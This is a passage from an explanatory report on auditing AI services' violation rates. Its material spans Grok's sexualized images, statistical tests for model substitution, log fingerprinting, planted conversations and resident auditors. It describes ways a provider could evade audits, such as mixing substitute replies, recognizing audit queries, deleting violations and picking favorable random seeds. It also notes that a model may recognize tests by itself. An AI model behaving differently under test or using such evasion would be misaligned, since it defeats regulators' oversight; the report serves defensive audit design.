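X also announced that nobody could use Grok's X account any longer to create "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This claim is much easier to test than "zero tolerance", although a grader would have to distinguish real people from invented ones. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. X announced the ban on January 14, a few days after limiting the feature to paying users, so the drop is mainly evidence about the earlier restrictions. Testing the ban would require images from later weeks.

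Elon Musk, who controls both companies, has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). The center's estimate does not contradict him, because its definition includes children in swimwear and a sample of images cannot show what Musk knew. An official would need internal records to establish what he knew.

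The governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already opened investigations when the center published its estimate on January 22. Individual examples were enough to justify them. AI Forensics reported suspected images of minors to French regulators. In February a committee of the US House of Representatives included the article by Conger and colleagues among its hearing documents.

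On November 23 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and Grok's current owner, alleging that it misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. Virginia's complaint cites the center's study for its figure of more than 20,000 images of children, according to AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026). The study's 95% interval starts slightly lower, at 19,000. But if every possible total is treated as equally likely before sampling, the sample makes it about 94% likely that the true number exceeded 20,000, which easily meets the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not."

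SpaceX's safety team has said that it blocked sexual prompts, and a company official told the New York City Council that Grok had appropriate controls. The first statement is specific enough to test against a sample from the same period and service. The claim that the controls were "appropriate" is harder to disprove by counting images, although thousands of sexualized images of children would be strong evidence against it. The states would still have to show what the company had told consumers and how reasonable consumers understood it.

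### Public posts and private chats

Outsiders could estimate Grok's rate because its account posted in public, but this access is fragile. Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how the center had collected data for an earlier study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked the group's own study of sexualized images (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*). In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal argument against such obstacles.

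Counts of public posts don't cover private use. X's new restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where AI Forensics found that the chatbot would produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Some users may have moved there when X tightened its rules. The fall from about half to under 10% is therefore an improvement for Grok's public account, but not evidence that Grok made fewer sexualized images overall.

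An auditor of private conversations has to work through the company, as EY did with Meta. The most useful addition to EY's procedure would be the check on graders described earlier, in which independent reviewers label samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. They could do this on the company's premises so that no conversations leave the building.

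## Services that run a different model from the one tested

An auditor who works through a company, as EY did at Meta, depends partly on what the company chooses to show. A provider can get a good result without improving its model by answering the auditor's queries with a better model than its customers get, leaving the worst conversations out of the logs, or behaving well only in the weeks it expects the audit to cover. Outsiders have found services running something other than the model they advertised, although few of these cases show that anyone meant to deceive.

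### Comparing a service with the original

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that define a trained model), and other companies run them for paying customers. A company can cut its costs by running a compressed version, and the customer sees only the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 Llama services from nine companies against the weights Meta had released.

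Gao and colleagues used a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the original model. Each prompt is sent several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and rarely give the same answer twice. The auditor then compares the differences between the two sets of replies with the variation within each set. Gao and colleagues measured these differences by lining up replies and counting the positions where they match.

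The gap between the two sets of replies will never be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. To find out, the auditor can mix all the replies together, split them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again, many times over. If the real gap is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service is not running the original model as published.

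The test flagged 11 of the 31 services. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance alone would flag fewer than one. Perplexity's service failed for every Llama model in the main tests, and Amazon's failed for several. Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every time. Liang co-founded Together, but the researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication. Each test cost less than $1.

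A failed test shows that a service's replies differ from the original model's, but not why. One prompt asked the models to continue a passage about a book of interviews with horror filmmakers. The original model continued it in three different ways, while three replies from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year. Perplexity's version was evidently less random, which could result from a different model, a compressed one or a single wrong setting. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect a model's output. The study therefore shows that undisclosed differences were common, but it is not evidence of intent.

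A gap between a service's model and the tested one also doesn't necessarily mean that the service behaves worse. On coding problems, the size of the gap explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. An official who finds a gap has good reason to measure the service's violation rate, but hasn't yet shown that the rate is higher.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test misses some substitutions. In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, its median detection rate across compressed or watermarked versions of a model was 77.4%. It detected nearly every swap between entirely different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between two Llama models.

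OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of models like GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders have no copy of the tested model to compare the service with. They can compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which reveals changes over time. But to find out whether customers get the model described in a system card, a regulator would need the developer to keep a copy of the tested version available.

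### Substituting only some of the replies

Later studies examined services with stronger motives to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The researchers ran Gao's test on three of them and compared the results with a second method, which identifies models by characteristic features in their replies. The two methods broadly agreed. For example, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. Resellers have a financial motive to charge for GPT-5 and deliver something else, but the statistics cannot show whether a reseller knew what its supplier was sending.

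A dishonest provider trying to avoid detection would use a substitute model for only some replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the provider could mix the substitute's replies with the correct model's, or detect questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the correct model. The study analyzed these as possible attacks and did not catch companies using them.

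Detecting a substitute model costs much more when the provider mixes its replies with those of the advertised model. Gao's test measures a squared distance, so if a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the measured gap shrinks to a hundredth of what a complete swap would produce. The auditor would then need roughly 100 times as many replies, or about 25,000 instead of 250. The original test cost less than $1, so this one would still cost under $100. An auditor with a modest budget can therefore overcome mixing, but no number of queries will help if the provider recognizes them and always answers them with the advertised model.

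*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a different method to detect partial substitution. The auditor runs an official copy of the model and calculates how likely that copy was to choose each word in the service's replies. This also requires access to the weights. Honest providers can appear to be substituting models, according to the study, because they choose their own settings for randomness, repetition and standing instructions and usually don't document them. An auditor should therefore compare a service with the whole range of legitimate settings. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by failing a service only if it differed from both accepted versions of the weights.

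Some settings matter to users as much as the choice of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, an audit with 80 queries flagged a change 78% of the time when the service used a different model, 61% of the time when the same model did a different amount of reasoning before answering, and only 8% of the time when its randomness changed slightly. A provider that reduces reasoning to save money is still serving the advertised model, but if the developer measured the model's violation rate at the higher setting, that rate may not apply to what customers receive.

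### Llama 4 and Volkswagen

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard version was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. The released version ranked around 30th when LMArena tested it.

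Meta deliberately submitted a special version, but its announcement had mentioned the experimental version, which makes an intent to deceive harder to prove. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. A consumer-protection case does not depend on intent. An official would ask whether a reasonable software developer who read about the ranking would have expected to download the model that earned it. The FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline.

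Volkswagen designed diesel cars to pass official emissions tests. Their software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The cars ran their full pollution controls during a test and reduced them on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the standard in the laboratory, so testing more cars there would not have revealed the discrepancy.

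The road measurements did not prove intent either. Establishing what had happened also took an insider and regulators' power to keep new cars off the market. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California regulators tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. They then threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models. In August 2015 an employee, against supervisors' instructions, told the regulators that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted the scheme the next month and pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017.

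Someone at Volkswagen wrote the software that recognized emissions tests, whereas a language model may recognize a test without anyone having designed it to. A gap between test results and real use is therefore weaker evidence of intent by an AI developer than by a carmaker.

### A regulator who poses as a customer

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a regulator that has approved a model and wants to know whether the service still behaves as it did at approval. The regulator can only send prompts, as any customer can.

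The regulator sends each prompt to both the approved model and the current service. Software scores each reply from 0 to 1 on one behavior, such as toxicity. As in the betting tests described earlier, the regulator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the two models differ. After each prompt, the balance changes as follows:

new balance = old balance × [1 + f(approved model's score) − f(current model's score)] ÷ e^ε

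Here f is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores more typical of the approved model. Its values always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If f gives 0.1 to the approved model's score and −0.1 to the current one's, and ε is zero, the balance grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such results in a row would turn the initial dollar into more than $20, and the regulator would conclude that the behavior has changed. If nothing has changed, the two values are equal on average and the balance has no tendency to grow.

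The regulator can use ε to set how much change to tolerate. At zero, the test checks for any change. A higher setting shrinks the balance a little after each prompt, so only larger changes can push it to $20.

The test is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the regulator keeps testing. If the network learns well enough to tell the two sets of scores apart, the test is also guaranteed to eventually detect any change larger than the tolerance, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

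To measure that, Richter and colleagues took three small open models and removed their safety training in stages, making ten altered versions of each. For the versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions took only hundreds of prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

These samples are tiny compared with the million summaries needed to test a claim of 1 in 100,000. They can be small because the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic replies, and because a score between 0 and 1 carries more information than a rare yes or no. The test is most useful between audits, when a small sample of replies can signal that a service has changed enough to need a new sample of real traffic.

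A regulator would have to solve some practical problems first. The approved model must remain available for comparison, so the regulator might have to require the developer to deposit a copy with a third party. The prompts must be new, because a provider could learn to recognize a public collection like the one Richter and colleagues used. The test also detects improvements, so it would flag a service that had become less toxic. It detects changes only in the behavior it scores, so a toxicity test would miss a model that had started inventing search results.

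### How an audit of logs can go wrong

Queries to the service reveal what it does now, but a violation rate has to come from the logs. A provider can distort each step of that measurement:

| What can go wrong | Check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations are missing from the logs | Fingerprints of the logs before the random draw, and planted conversations | Deletions before the fingerprint, if the provider can recognize the planted ones |
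| The logs leave out a product | Comparison with billing and server records, and sworn testimony from engineers | A product nobody mentions or bills for |
| The audit covers unusually good weeks | Dates that the auditor picks at random afterward | Short problems between the chosen dates |
| The definition of a violation is too narrow | Rules that the auditor fixes in advance, plus a count under a broader rule | Harm that nobody thought to define |
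| The grader favors the provider | Independent labels for flagged and unflagged replies | Very rare violations among the unflagged |
| The service behaves differently for the audit | Unannounced queries and proof of which model answered | A model that recognizes tests by itself |

The provider should commit to a set of logs before it knows which conversations the auditor will examine. It computes a fingerprint code for each conversation, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single code remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The provider sends the final code to the regulator every day. The code reveals nothing about the conversations.

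The provider can later prove that a particular conversation was in that day's logs by supplying one code from each level of the tree, or about 30 codes for a billion conversations. If a user deletes a conversation, the provider can erase the text but keep its fingerprint, so the auditor can still count how many conversations have been deleted.

The sample should be drawn only after that, using random numbers the provider does not control. Suppose a company has graded its own logs and knows that its true violation rate is 0.2%, twice the claimed ceiling. Under the earlier rule, a sample of 10,000 replies would expose this about 84% of the time. But if the company may choose the starting number for the random draw, it can try different numbers in private and submit one that produces a sample that passes. With 18 tries, it would have about a 95% chance of finding one, and the sample would look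 random to anyone who checked it. The regulator can prevent this by supplying the number itself or by using a public source, such as a lottery draw on a date agreed in advance.

Unannounced dates work in a similar way. If a provider served a worse model on a quarter of days, an auditor who picked ten days at random would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of those days. The auditor should pick from past dates, after the provider has fingerprinted its logs, so that the provider cannot prepare for them.

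Fingerprints cannot reveal conversations that the provider never recorded, so the auditor needs independent records to detect them. A provider that charges by the amount of text processed has to keep accounts, which the auditor can compare with the logs. If customers paid for 100 billion words in October and the logs contain 80 billion, the logs are incomplete. Engineers can also testify about which systems keep logs. Gaps need not be deliberate. In the copyright case, 88 million more ChatGPT conversations turned up after the parties had agreed on a sample.

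### Sixty planted conversations

An auditor who plants conversations by talking to the service as an ordinary user should later look for them in the complete list of conversations, because a random sample of 10,000 from a billion would almost certainly contain none of them.

If the provider withholds 5% of its logs at random and the auditor has planted 60 conversations, the chance that all 60 appear is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To detect the loss of 1% of the logs with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 300 planted conversations.

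| What the provider does | Chance that 60 harmless planted conversations reveal it |
|---|---|
| Withholds 5% at random and recognizes none of the planted ones | 95% |
| Withholds 5% at random and recognizes half of them | 79% |
| Withholds 1% at random and recognizes none | 45% |
| Withholds 5% and recognizes all of them | 0% |
| Withholds only conversations that contain violations | 0% |

If the provider can recognize every planted conversation, it can keep them all and delete whatever else it likes. The auditor will then find all 60, and the 95% figure will be meaningless. The provider might recognize them by new accounts, payment cards from the same bank, connections from a government office or prompts from public collections. The best way to prevent this is to use real customers' conversations. After the period ends, the auditor could recruit people who used the service during it and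 ask them for copies of their old conversations. The provider could not have recognized these at the time, because nobody had chosen them yet.

Withholding conversations at random is also the least useful way to cheat, because removing 5% of them leaves the violation rate in the rest about the same. A provider that wanted a lower rate would delete violations. It could cut a rate of 0.2% to 0.1% by removing only about one conversation in 1,000, and planting harmless conversations would never reveal the deletions.

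The auditor therefore needs to plant some conversations in which the model misbehaves. If the provider deletes half of all violations, planting five gives the auditor about a 97% chance of catching the deletions. GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment rules on 21% of the company's difficult prompts, so an auditor with similarly difficult prompts would need about 24 attempts to get five violations. If the provider uses a filter to decide what to delete, it should delete the auditor's violations at about the same rate as anyone else's.

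A missing conversation is evidence of a gap in the logs, but the auditor still has to find the cause. If three of 60 conversations are missing, the best estimate is that 5% of the logs are gone, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%. The provider may have an innocent explanation, such as a server failure or a setting that excluded the account. That explanation is much less believable if most of the missing conversations contain violations.

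### Proving which model answered

A provider could keep perfect logs and still run one model for the auditor and another for everybody else. Hardware attestation, in which a machine signs a proof of which model it is running, takes relatively few resources, but each proof covers only the machine that produced it. A provider with 10,000 machines could run the approved model on ten of them and send the auditor's queries there. To close this gap, every customer's app could require a valid signature before sending a message, or the auditor could check the signatures on conversations planted among ordinary traffic.

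Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which relies on mathematical proofs instead of trusted hardware. The provider commits to a particular model, then proves that each reply came from it. Earlier methods were far too slow for this. Gao and colleagues mention one from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

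Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve still has a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a design in which only part of the model works on each word.) No provider would accept that overhead for every reply, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. If the provider had to prove one reply in 1,000, chosen at random after it had sent them all, its total computation would rise by roughly 7% to 10%. If it had used a substitute model for 1% of replies, proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would have about a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

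A proof that a service runs the tested model would also have to cover the service's standing instructions. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed a change to its instructions, so a proof that the same model was running would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem. A proof allows an auditor to apply measurements of the tested model to the service that customers use, but it does not show that the model behaves well.

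### Auditors inside the company

Several of these checks require someone who can see how the company's systems work. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the leading AI companies need deep, secure and timely access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. They propose the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so an auditor who reaches the second still has to take some of the company's claims on trust.

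In October 2026 Anthropic went further than most companies have by giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

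Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. These redactions must fall into narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to a company statement quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

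The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the post, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories in the announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, so readers learned how much they had to take on trust but couldn't check the reasoning.

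In September, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

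There is also some evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR has also published a conclusion Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

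The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A regulator that wanted to rely on resident auditors would need a law or settlement that prevents the company from ending the arrangement over unwelcome findings.

METR's first reports cover the risks of AI research rather than violation rates among users, but the same access would also be useful for a log audit. Someone who can read the code that directs users' messages to different models can see whether the auditor's account gets special treatment. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To make a violation rate repeatable, auditors would need a written procedure that a second team could follow and get a similar answer.

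### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Companies can object to the cost of these checks, which varies widely. The outside checks are cheap, since even a test for partial substitution costs under $100 in queries and planting 60 conversations takes a few days' work. Resident auditors and proofs for individual replies cost much more. A regulator could start with the cheap checks for every provider and order the expensive ones only when a service fails a comparison or a planted conversation goes missing. A provider skilled enough to recognize the cheap checks would never trigger the expensive ones, so the regulator should also choose a few companies at random for a full audit.

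Security is a more serious objection. Thieves could steal an auditor's copy of the logs, and knowledge of how a model works could help competitors or attackers. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything. But an auditor measuring a violation rate doesn't need training methods or model designs, which appear to be among the things Anthropic most wants to protect. The auditor needs the logs, the grader and the system that directs messages to models, and can examine all three on the company's premises and take away only counts. Because the company would then control the machines auditors work on, the fingerprints and random numbers should be fixed before they arrive.

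Planted conversations and unannounced queries work only while the provider cannot recognize them, but the other checks do not depend on secrecy. Even a provider that knows exactly how the auditor will draw a random sample from fingerprinted logs can improve its chances of passing only by having fewer violations in those logs. A regulator can therefore publish nearly the whole procedure, including how many conversations it plants each year, and keep secret only the accounts and the prompts.
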